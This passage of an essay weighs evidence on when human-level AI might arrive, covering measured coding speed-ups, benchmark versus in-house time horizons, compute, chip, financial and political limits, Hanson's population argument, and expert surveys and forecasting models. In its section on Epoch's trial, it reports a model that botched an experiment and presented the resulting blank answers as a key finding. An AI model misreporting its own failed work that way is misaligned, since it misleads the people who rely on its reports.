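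Direct measurements of the speed-up are few and flawed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR in which sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster, so programmers' own impressions of the speed-up can be wrong.

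The tools have improved greatly since the trial, which has become hard to repeat. When METR tried with newer tools, many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and some held back tasks they expected to need it for. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so leaving them out lowers the measured speed-up. Other biases raise it. If AI takes one hour to do a ten-hour job that nobody would otherwise have done, it hasn't saved nine hours. Coding is also only part of a project. If it takes half the time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast.

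The best-placed outside assessment of an AI laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it can plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

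The introduction of reasoning models could explain the recent speedup without a feedback loop. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced these models, while Anthropic's sped up in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, so Anthropic may have adopted the same training later. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that it also fits one large jump followed by a moderate acceleration.

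If reasoning training explains the change, Anthropic's new pace should hold steady, as OpenAI's did after 2024, but if AI is speeding up the research, the pace should keep increasing with each generation of models. AI probably now gives AI researchers real help, which it did not in the 1960s or 1980s, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

### Work without an answer key

Reinforcement learning has produced its largest gains in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to learn whether a choice was good. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continued on checkable tasks. But when METR asked models to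 design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI's trial of models on its own work supports the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues warn that the 65% scored by October's leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, doesn't mean the work is 65% automated. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the results. One model, asked to run a small experiment on other models, gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. But Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

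In November, all six models fell short of Epoch's staff standard on every task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Models also rated their own output above better work by people. This bias is a serious obstacle to training them on open-ended tasks, because it makes them poor judges of their own attempts.

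The gap is wider in the companies' own records. OpenAI and Google have both estimated time horizons from the work their staff give to AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these estimates with the horizons inferred from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

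Part of this gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only on much shorter tasks. The 26.7-hour horizon is also inferred from index scores rather than measured. Even so, these two problems would have to account for a very large ratio.

The delay depends on whether the gap is growing. If it stays at a factor of 33, the delay is about five doublings, or twenty months at one doubling every four months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continued, skill at real work could fall further behind benchmark scores every year. This evidence covers only four months at one company, and extending it should be the priority for further data collection.

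### Is this the old brittleness?

The system that reported blank answers as a discovery made a similar mistake to an expert system that added a controller to an order for a spare disk drive. Both continued their procedures when any competent person would have seen that something was wrong. Both kinds of system also do best where their makers could define success in advance.

The present boom differs from the earlier ones in how its systems' weaknesses get fixed. An expert system improved only where an engineer wrote another rule, whereas a new language model usually improves on many tasks at once, including some that its developers never considered. For example, scores on the WeirdML benchmark have kept rising even though developers probably haven't trained their models for it.

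The resemblance would be much stronger if developers had to build a separate training programme for every kind of open-ended work, and training on one kind did little to improve performance on the others. Laboratories would then face the same kind of costs as DEC's customers did. An organisation such as Epoch could test for this by keeping a varied set of its own tasks secret, having people grade the results without knowing who or what produced them, and repeating the test over several generations of models. If scores on the secret tasks stayed flat while the benchmark index rose by another 30 points, progress would be brittle in the old sense. If the secret-task scores rose too, the present gap would look more like a delay.

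Between the first two rounds of Epoch's trial, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82%, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%, even though OpenAI's newer model had a better benchmark score and lower pretraining loss. The rounds were only weeks apart, and no model passed a task in either. The results show that AI performance on open-ended work can improve quickly, but that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee improvement.

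### What is left of the argument from past booms?

Hanson's argument assumes that the present boom rests on the same kind of evidence as the earlier ones, and this premise has weakened more than his others. In 1965 Simon could point to a few programs that solved small problems. Forecasters now have several years of measurements across dozens of subjects, a method for predicting part of the gain from more computing, and proofs that specialists had sought for generations. Revenue from AI products has also already exceeded anything in the 1980s.

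Hanson's historical premises still hold, since measurements from 2026 can't change how earlier forecasts turned out. He concludes from them that people underestimate how much a machine must do to replace a worker, and that conclusion has even gained support. In 2015 it would have seemed natural to assume that a system able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis could also plan a small experiment and notice that a fifth of the results were missing.

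Hanson's argument is now weakest where it bases a forecast on the five failed booms, because the sixth differs from them in breadth, use and returns to computing. His conclusion could still be right, but it would need evidence about present systems, such as in-house time horizons that stop growing or open-ended scores that stay flat for several generations.

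## What could halt progress for decades?

Even if present methods could produce human-level AI, developers might never achieve it. They could run short of chips, electricity or data. Investors could stop funding them, or governments could forbid the work. Hanson also fears a shrinking population, but that danger would take effect more slowly.

### How many more triplings?

Training compute has grown more than fourfold a year in the deep-learning era, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, last updated in October 2026. Higher spending accounts for a factor of about 2.5 and better chips for the rest. So the growth depends mostly on companies spending far more every year, which cannot go on for long.

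Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If world output is $120 trillion, 1% of it is $1.2 trillion, about 30 times what Anthropic spends now, and 5% is $6 trillion. If Anthropic's spending tripled every year, it would reach 1% in slightly more than three years.

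| | Yearly spending now | Triplings to reach 1% of world output | Triplings to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing | $40 billion | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| All AI chips and data centres | About $1 trillion | 0.2 | 1.6 |

A company that started at Anthropic's level and tripled every year would reach 1% of world output around the end of 2029 and 5% in mid-2031. The industry as a whole has much less room to grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total for AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, which is already almost 1% of world output. The big cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, and if the whole industry grew at that rate, it would reach 5% during 2030.

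A leading lab can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20% and grow a third faster than the total have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the supply of chips.

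### Chips, electricity and data

One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes all the leading AI chips. Its most advanced factories used to work mainly for phone makers, so AI companies could get more chips by outbidding them. AI now uses about half of those factories' capacity, so after one more doubling, further growth will have to wait for new factories. Those need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind.

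80,000 Hours thinks that from 2029 ASML, even at full capacity, might make only enough chipmaking machines for chip production to grow by 20% a year. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, available computing power would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year, compared with about 3 now. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a larger slowdown, to a factor of 1.25 a year by 2031, mainly because of limits on the same machines.

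Bigger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a laboratory can rent chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next, so the delays add up. Epoch AI estimates that the delays would push the first trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

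That slowdown is only partly visible so far. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, with hints of a further slowdown that are not statistically significant. But OpenAI's spending has tripled yearly, faster than the 2.2-fold growth assumed in the estimate of lead times. Earlier warnings of a slowdown came too soon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that one "may have already begun" when a model from 2020 was still among the largest.

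Electricity looks easier to obtain than chips. AI could use 4% or more of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would raise that to 40%. Building so many power plants would be slow, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price to get it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that sites of the size planned for 2030 could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ calculations, which is 500 to 15,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Limits on power would therefore still allow a great deal of growth this decade.

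AI developers could run short of training data because the supply of human writing is limited. Under the usual rule for matching text to model size, a training run with a hundred times the computing power needs about ten times as much text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judges that developers can overcome this problem with the help of images, video and text written by models. In mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, a model's correct solutions can also be used to train the next model. Open-ended work is harder to check, so a data shortage could hold back progress there for much longer.

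### What slower growth would do to progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how less computing power would affect AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. In the model, a system's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers also need computing power for the experiments that improve those algorithms, so a chip shortage slows progress by reducing both the size of training runs and the number of experiments.

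If computing power for both purposes grows at a rate *g*, the model gives:

growth of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

Here γ measures how much the horizon gains from extra training compute, λ how much research gains from extra experiments, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The best estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. Whatever the exact values, halving *g* halves the growth of the horizon as long as they stay constant.

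Using OpenAI's spending plans, Whitfill and colleagues projected that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the projected delay was seven years.

Those dates are based on the horizon doubling every seven months, but it has been doubling faster. The table applies the same proportional rule to the earlier example, in which the horizon grows from twelve hours to a working year of 2,000 hours. Its figures are based on the horizon doubling every four months while computing power triples every year.

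| Yearly growth in computing power | Horizon doubles every | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, the recent pace | 4 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.56-fold, ASML at its limit | 10 months | 6 years |
| 1.25-fold, the gloomier forecast | 20 months | 12 years |
| 1.03-fold, spending grows with the economy and chips stop improving | 12 years | 92 years |

The first three rows are only years apart. A delay of almost a century appears only in the last row, where chips get no cheaper or faster for decades. Epoch AI expects no sudden halt around 2029, because even flat spending adds to the stock of chips for years and each new generation of chips is better than the last.

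The proportional rule is uncertain. Its experimental support comes from two families of models, in which the gains levelled off slightly at the largest sizes. If that pattern is real, the delays would be longer. Recent history suggests instead that the rule overstates the delays. Horizons grew faster once reasoning models arrived, even though growth in the world's computing power had slowed, so a new method can evidently make up for some missing chips. The model also excludes a feedback loop in which AI researchers speed up progress without extra computing power.

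Some forecasters think that if human-level AI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, it will become less likely to arrive in any given year, mainly because computing power will grow more slowly. An invented number shows the effect. If each tripling of computing power had a one-in-ten chance of being enough for human-level AI, the chance would be 10% a year while computing power tripled every year. If computing power grew 1.56-fold a year, a tripling would take about two and a half years, and the yearly chance would drop to about 4%. At 1.25-fold growth, it would be about 2%.

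The supply of researchers could also limit progress. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and no field can keep growing tenfold every four years. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 2028 to 2032, either AI will start doing enough of the research and earning enough money to sustain its own growth, or progress will slow. Trillions of dollars in revenue could loosen these limits, however. TSMC invested only $150 billion over five years, and with such strong demand for chips from AI companies, it could afford far more.

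### A financial crash

Investors could lose patience with AI before progress reaches any physical limit. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described AI's financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. The large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost that much in market value in one week of November, though prices partly recovered and the damage to other markets was limited.

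One "circular" deal is between Nvidia and OpenAI, as Sarah West of the AI Now Institute described to Hendrix (2025) in *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* Nvidia gives OpenAI money for each gigawatt of data centre it opens, and OpenAI uses the money to buy Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI's customers stopped paying, Nvidia would lose both an investment and a buyer.

The economist Ryan Cummings said in the same discussion that four technology companies had spent $335 billion on buildings and equipment in a year, while their AI products brought in $15 to $20 billion. AI revenue has grown a lot since then, and the leading AI companies now take in about $100 billion a year, but the same four companies' investment has nearly doubled, according to a forecast by the chip analyst Dylan Patel. Cummings expected a crash to be milder than the one in 2008, because Americans hold more of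 their wealth in houses than in technology shares and banks were less exposed, but the borrowing since then weakens that argument.

Technologies have usually survived such crashes. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how American railway companies borrowed heavily to build lines the country did not yet need. When investors stopped buying their bonds, many of the companies went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, which set off the panic of 1873. Yet the railways proved worthwhile in the long run, and the country's track had more than doubled by 1890. After the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq took fifteen years to return to its peak, but in the meantime Google and Facebook found ways to make fortunes from online advertising.

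An AI crash would leave behind less useful equipment than the railway crash did, because track lasts for decades and chips are out of date within a few years. A better guide to the delay is how long buyers would take to return to their pre-crash annual purchases of computing power.

Suppose a crash cuts yearly spending on AI chips by 90%. Spending then grows by 10% a year, and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past. The computing power bought each year then grows by 43% annually (1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43) and returns to its old level in a little over six years. If chips stop improving and spending grows by only 3% a year, the recovery takes 78 years.

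A crash therefore delays AI by decades only if something else goes wrong too. Chipmakers might be unable to pay for new generations of factories, or the crash might happen because customers found that AI could not do the work. Customers reached that conclusion about expert systems, and attendance at AI conferences then took about 25 years to recover. If investors had merely overpaid for a useful product, they would probably return much sooner.

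### Votes, pauses and treaties

A town can vote to block a data centre, but the developer will look for another site. The threat is greater if many places refuse at once, since AI depends on relatively few large sites. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's records hold about 44% of the world's AI computing power. Even so, widespread opposition would mostly delay construction. Environmental reviews of American federal projects took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. If every new data centre had to wait that long, expansion would pause for several years and resume once the first projects cleared review.

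When one laboratory pauses training, its rivals can keep going. If the leader stops for a year and the next company is three months behind, the best available AI arrives about three months late. A company that pauses can make its own systems safer, but it can hardly cause a stall by itself. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused at the end of 2025, others would still have held at least 80% of the world's AI computing power, though many of them were not training leading models.

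An international halt could last much longer. It would also be easier to enforce than most bans on software, because governments could watch a handful of chip factories and the one company that makes the factories' most advanced machines. But a fixed limit on computing power would weaken every year, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips when governments sign the treaty would need only 100 six years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research as well as chips. A halt would slow the improvement in algorithms, since researchers need large experiments to find the best ones, but probably wouldn't stop it.

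Governments would also have strong reasons to cheat. 80,000 Hours expects that even a severe crackdown driven by public opposition would not last forever, because the military and economic advantages of AI are so large. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an agreement of this kind can last more than fifty years, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested bombs since it took effect in 1970. One such country might be enough to end a halt on AI, because if it built human-level AI, it could copy it at little cost.

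A halt of ten or twenty years seems possible if the United States and China both want one, perhaps after a disaster. A century-long halt would need the support of many successive governments in every country able to build advanced AI.

### A shrinking population

Hanson's argument that falling population could stop innovation needs several steps to reach that conclusion. He sets them out in the Overcoming Bias post *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate* and in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, roughly as follows:

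1. Most economic growth comes from innovation.
2. The amount of innovation each year is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. People find the easiest ideas first, but a richer world is better at pursuing the harder ones, and the two effects have about cancelled out.
3. Because of low fertility, world population will peak in about thirty years and then fall.
4. The economy will shrink with it. When it is at 40% of its peak, it will produce at most 40% as many innovations a year.
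5. The decline will last for centuries, until groups that have many children, such as the Amish, make up much of the population.

A reader objected that this shows only that innovation slows, not that it stops. Hanson answered that the total is what matters. If population halves every 60 years and innovation falls in step, each 60-year period brings half as much innovation as the one before, so the total over all future time is only twice what the first period brings.

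*How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* turns this into a deadline. Suppose one economy doubles every *D* years, while another of the same starting size halves every *H* years. The growing economy produces as much in *T* years as the shrinking one ever will, where:

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson takes *D* as 23.9 years, the world economy's average doubling time since 1980, and *H* as 60 years, which corresponds to about 1.5 children per woman. The formula then gives 43 years' worth of innovation after the peak. Adding the thirty years before the peak, he concludes that the world has about 73 years' worth of innovation left, as much as steady growth would have brought by 2097. The total is 58 years if population declines faster and 92 years if it declines more slowly.

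The same assumptions show how much the decline would delay human-level AI. If the economy starts to shrink in 2054, the innovation that steady growth would have brought by a given date arrives later:

| Arrival of human-level AI if the economy kept growing | Arrival if it shrinks from 2054 |
|---|---|
| 2050 | 2050 |
| 2070 | 2077 |
| 2080 | 2105 |
| 2090 | 2168 |
| After 2097 | Not until population recovers |

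In Hanson's shrinking world, AI that needs ten more years of work could arrive sixty years later. Of the mechanisms discussed here, only this shrinkage turns a moderately long wait into one as long as Hanson predicts without a disaster. The earlier example assumed that human-level AI needs four more ideas as important as deep learning, and put its arrival around 2090. With the shrinkage, it would arrive nearer 2170.

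The table also shows that the decline makes no difference if AI arrives before the middle of the century. Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Even if AI arrived twenty years later than that, it would still come before the decline Hanson predicts. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, however, Hanson calls human-level AI before the decline an "off chance" and says his default picture of the future is now several centuries of economic decline, starting in about forty years.

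Even if AI takes longer, Hanson probably starts the decline too early. His calculation has the economy shrinking as soon as population does, but he also notes that world output per person last doubled in about 19 years, a growth rate of 3.7% a year. A population that halves every 60 years falls by only about 1.2% a year. The economy would therefore still be growing by a few per cent a year when population peaks, and it would start to shrink only after innovation had slowed a great deal. Hanson allows that the economy might peak later than population, but doesn't think such corrections change the result much. Even a twenty-year delay would matter a lot, because a large economy produces a large share of all innovation in its last decades of growth.

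AI research is also too small a part of the economy for its growth to depend closely on the economy's size. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold while world population barely changed. Even if the population shrank, the number of AI researchers could keep growing for decades as people moved from other work, and a labor shortage would be a strong reason to move them. AI below human level would cancel out the decline in Hanson's main example if it raised output per person by an extra 1.2% a year.

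### War and collapse

A war over Taiwan is the most likely way for chip supplies to stop suddenly. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. Fighting would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories there. But laboratories could keep using the chips they had, and new factories in the United States might restore some supply within a couple of years. Governments at war might also spend more on AI.

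A nuclear war or a pandemic far worse than Covid could do much more damage. Chipmaking depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, and survivors struggling to grow food would not rebuild that supply chain soon. A collapse on that scale could delay AI by a century.

### Which causes could last a century?

A crash, a war over Taiwan or a wave of local votes would delay AI by a few months to perhaps fifteen years. Progress could then resume from where it stopped, because the published methods and trained models would still exist. One of these events would have to happen repeatedly to delay AI by a century.

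Limits on chips and power last longer but are unlikely to bring growth close to zero. Even growth of 1.25-fold a year would multiply computing power about 800 times over thirty years. If human-level AI still didn't exist by then, the main cause would be a lack of ideas rather than a lack of chips.

That leaves three causes that could hold AI back for a century: an enforced international halt, a collapse of industrial society and Hanson's shrinking population. A halt or a collapse could do so however close AI already is to human level. Population decline would have no effect until about 2054 at the earliest, so it could cause such a long delay only if something else, such as a long political halt, first kept human-level AI out of reach for nearly thirty years of heavy investment. On Hanson's figures, if laboratories resumed work in 2070, the economy would already be 17% smaller than at its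 peak.

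## When do surveys and forecasting models expect superintelligence?

The risk of a very long wait depends partly on how soon human-level AI would otherwise arrive. The population decline Hanson predicts matters only if human-level AI still doesn't exist by the middle of the century, and a war or treaty can't delay a machine that already exists. Forecasts range from 2027 into the next century. Most surveys ask about human-level AI, so a date for superintelligence also requires an estimate of how long it will take to get from one to the other.

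### What AI researchers expect

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. The third round, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely, and the combined answers did not reach a 50% chance until 2116.

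These dates are hard to reconcile, and Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey's results "full of contradictions". Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, yet the date for jobs is 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the difference to the time businesses need to adopt a technology. But respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so adoption can explain the gap only if many of them ignored the instruction.

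The order of the questions may explain more. Brauner, Korzekwa and their co-authors (2024) report that the question about all jobs came after questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work will probably notice more obstacles than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

Hanson gave a similar explanation for a similar gap in an earlier survey. By his reasoning, the later date, 2116, is the better one because it comes from people who had real jobs in mind. It is also fairly near his own median of 2150.

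But the later date was even less stable than the earlier one. In 2022 the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for jobs. A year later, after ChatGPT had appeared, the date for tasks had moved 13 years closer, to 2047, and the date for jobs 48 years closer, to 2116. In both rounds the wait for jobs was nearly four times the wait for tasks. If thinking about specific jobs, such as surgeon, had given respondents a firm grasp of the obstacles, a year of news about chatbots should not have changed their answer so much. The gap between the two dates is a good reason to distrust both, and it gives little reason to prefer the later one.

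Until 2023, the wait experts expected for human-level AI had hardly shortened. Those surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave dates between 2040 and 2050, about 30 to 40 years ahead. The expected wait was 45 years in the 2016 survey and 38 years in the 2022 survey, which fits Hanson's remark that researchers usually put human-level AI 40 or 50 years away. It fell to 24 years in the 2023 survey.

These dates all depend, too, on how the questions are worded and how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts asked some people for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone being reached, and asked others for the chance of reaching it within fixed numbers of years. Asking about fixed numbers of years tends to produce later dates. The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski,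 2024) examines the choices involved in this analysis.

Suppose five researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 60%, 55%, 55%, 5% and 0%. The middle researcher thinks it more likely than not, but the average chance is 35%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later than the middle researcher's curve. This sort of choice about how to combine answers probably explains why one analysis of the 2016 answers gives 2056 and another 2061. The choice of curve matters most for dates such as 2116, far beyond the years that many respondents considered.

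AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate at about 15%. The researchers found that most groups responded at similar rates, so there is no clear sign that enthusiasts dominated. A harder problem is that people who know how to build AI may not be good at predicting its progress.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers answered the 2024 round in December of that year. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, less than two years after the survey. An error of 28 years in a 30-year forecast suggests that researchers had little idea how far away the milestone was.

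### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views, between 20 April and 11 May, of a panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) and others. The panel's members answer new questions every month, so they can learn from their mistakes, unlike respondents to a one-off survey.

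The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a person. It therefore requires more skill than ordinary human-level work but is less strict about price.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

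People often quote the 2050 date without the "if", which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Multiplying each conditional chance by 0.8 gives the overall chance:

| By the year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2058 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures reaches 50% in the late 2050s. There is also a 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century that AGI exists. That 20% covers a long stall, an international halt, a collapse of civilisation, and a dispute in which capable systems exist but half the panel refuses to call them AGI.

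The calculation is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 100%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 30%, 50% and 60% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 40% and 30%, with a median of 30%. For the real panel, the estimate could be too high or too low, and it is impossible to tell which without the individual answers.

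The Institute has had trouble before with questions about what panelists will say. In 2025 it asked them what percentage of the panel would judge AI progress by 2030 to have been "rapid", and the average expert answered 23%. It then reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the two differ. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The Institute corrected its wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

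The AGI question avoids that mistake because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree. But that agreement could come years after the first system that meets the definition.

In the same round, panelists also divided their probability among levels of impact that AI might have reached by 2040. Experts put 35% on an impact about as large as that of electricity, 24% on one as large as that of farming, and 11% on one comparable to the rise of humans. As a rough check, the 11% is reasonably consistent with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 if, in about half the cases where AGI arrives by then, it quickly leads to AI far beyond human level.

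### A model based on coding speed

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, gets much earlier dates by modelling how AI speeds up AI research. It wrote AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes its human developers within about two years. The group's August 2026 model starts with the "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

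A simple version of the model needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's founders, estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. Since a speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help at all, the model tracks the amount above 1, which he thought was doubling every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19:

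months remaining = 5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. Changing the inputs moves the date as follows:

| Assumption changed | Months remaining | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up is 4 times | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up is 1.2 times | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
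| Automated coder needs a 100-fold speed-up | 33 | May 2029 |
| Speed-up is now 1.04, doubles every 10 months and must reach 100 | 113 | Early 2036 |

The present speed-up is uncertain because most of the evidence comes from programmers' own impressions. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times in April 2026. METR's attempts to measure it with newer tools gave only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low. If people always overstated the gain by the same factor, however, the doubling time in the model would not change.

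The last row combines a very low starting point with slow growth and a very demanding target, and the automated coder still arrives within ten years. A delay of several decades would require growth to stop. The formula can't predict whether it will, because it assumes steady exponential growth. AI's judgment and honesty might also improve more slowly than its technical skill, so AI coders would still need human supervision. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, thought the full model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

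The full model adds changes in computing power and the effect of automated researchers on their own progress. It can also set the coding target from AI companies' revenue or from METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for each by judgment, and the group admits its members may have been biased towards numbers that fitted their existing views.

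An automated coder would not be human-level AI, since research also involves choosing what to try. The group's next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. The milestone after that is an AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to superintelligence.

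All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group chose this assumption in August, after realising that its members had interpreted previous forecasts in different ways. The assumption makes the model's dates earlier than they would be in a forecast of what will happen, and the difference could be large if governments act to slow AI.

### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group changed its dates sharply. METR had assessed Anthropic and suggested that progress there was about twice its historical rate, guessing that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster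 employees don't increase.

All the group's members now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They support this with several calculations:

- If the recent pace continues without accelerating further, AI's judgment about which research to pursue reaches the required level between July and the end of 2027.
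- Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of the August model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the calculations rely heavily on the same company's recent progress, so one unusual burst of improvement could distort several of them at once. METR also said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace would not surprise it. If the pace were 1.3 times and AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the historical pace.

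METR's estimate was also far above what the August model predicted. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI speed-up of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Either the model was wrong about how automation affects research, or METR's estimate is too high. In both cases, the new median of 2027 should probably come with wide uncertainty.

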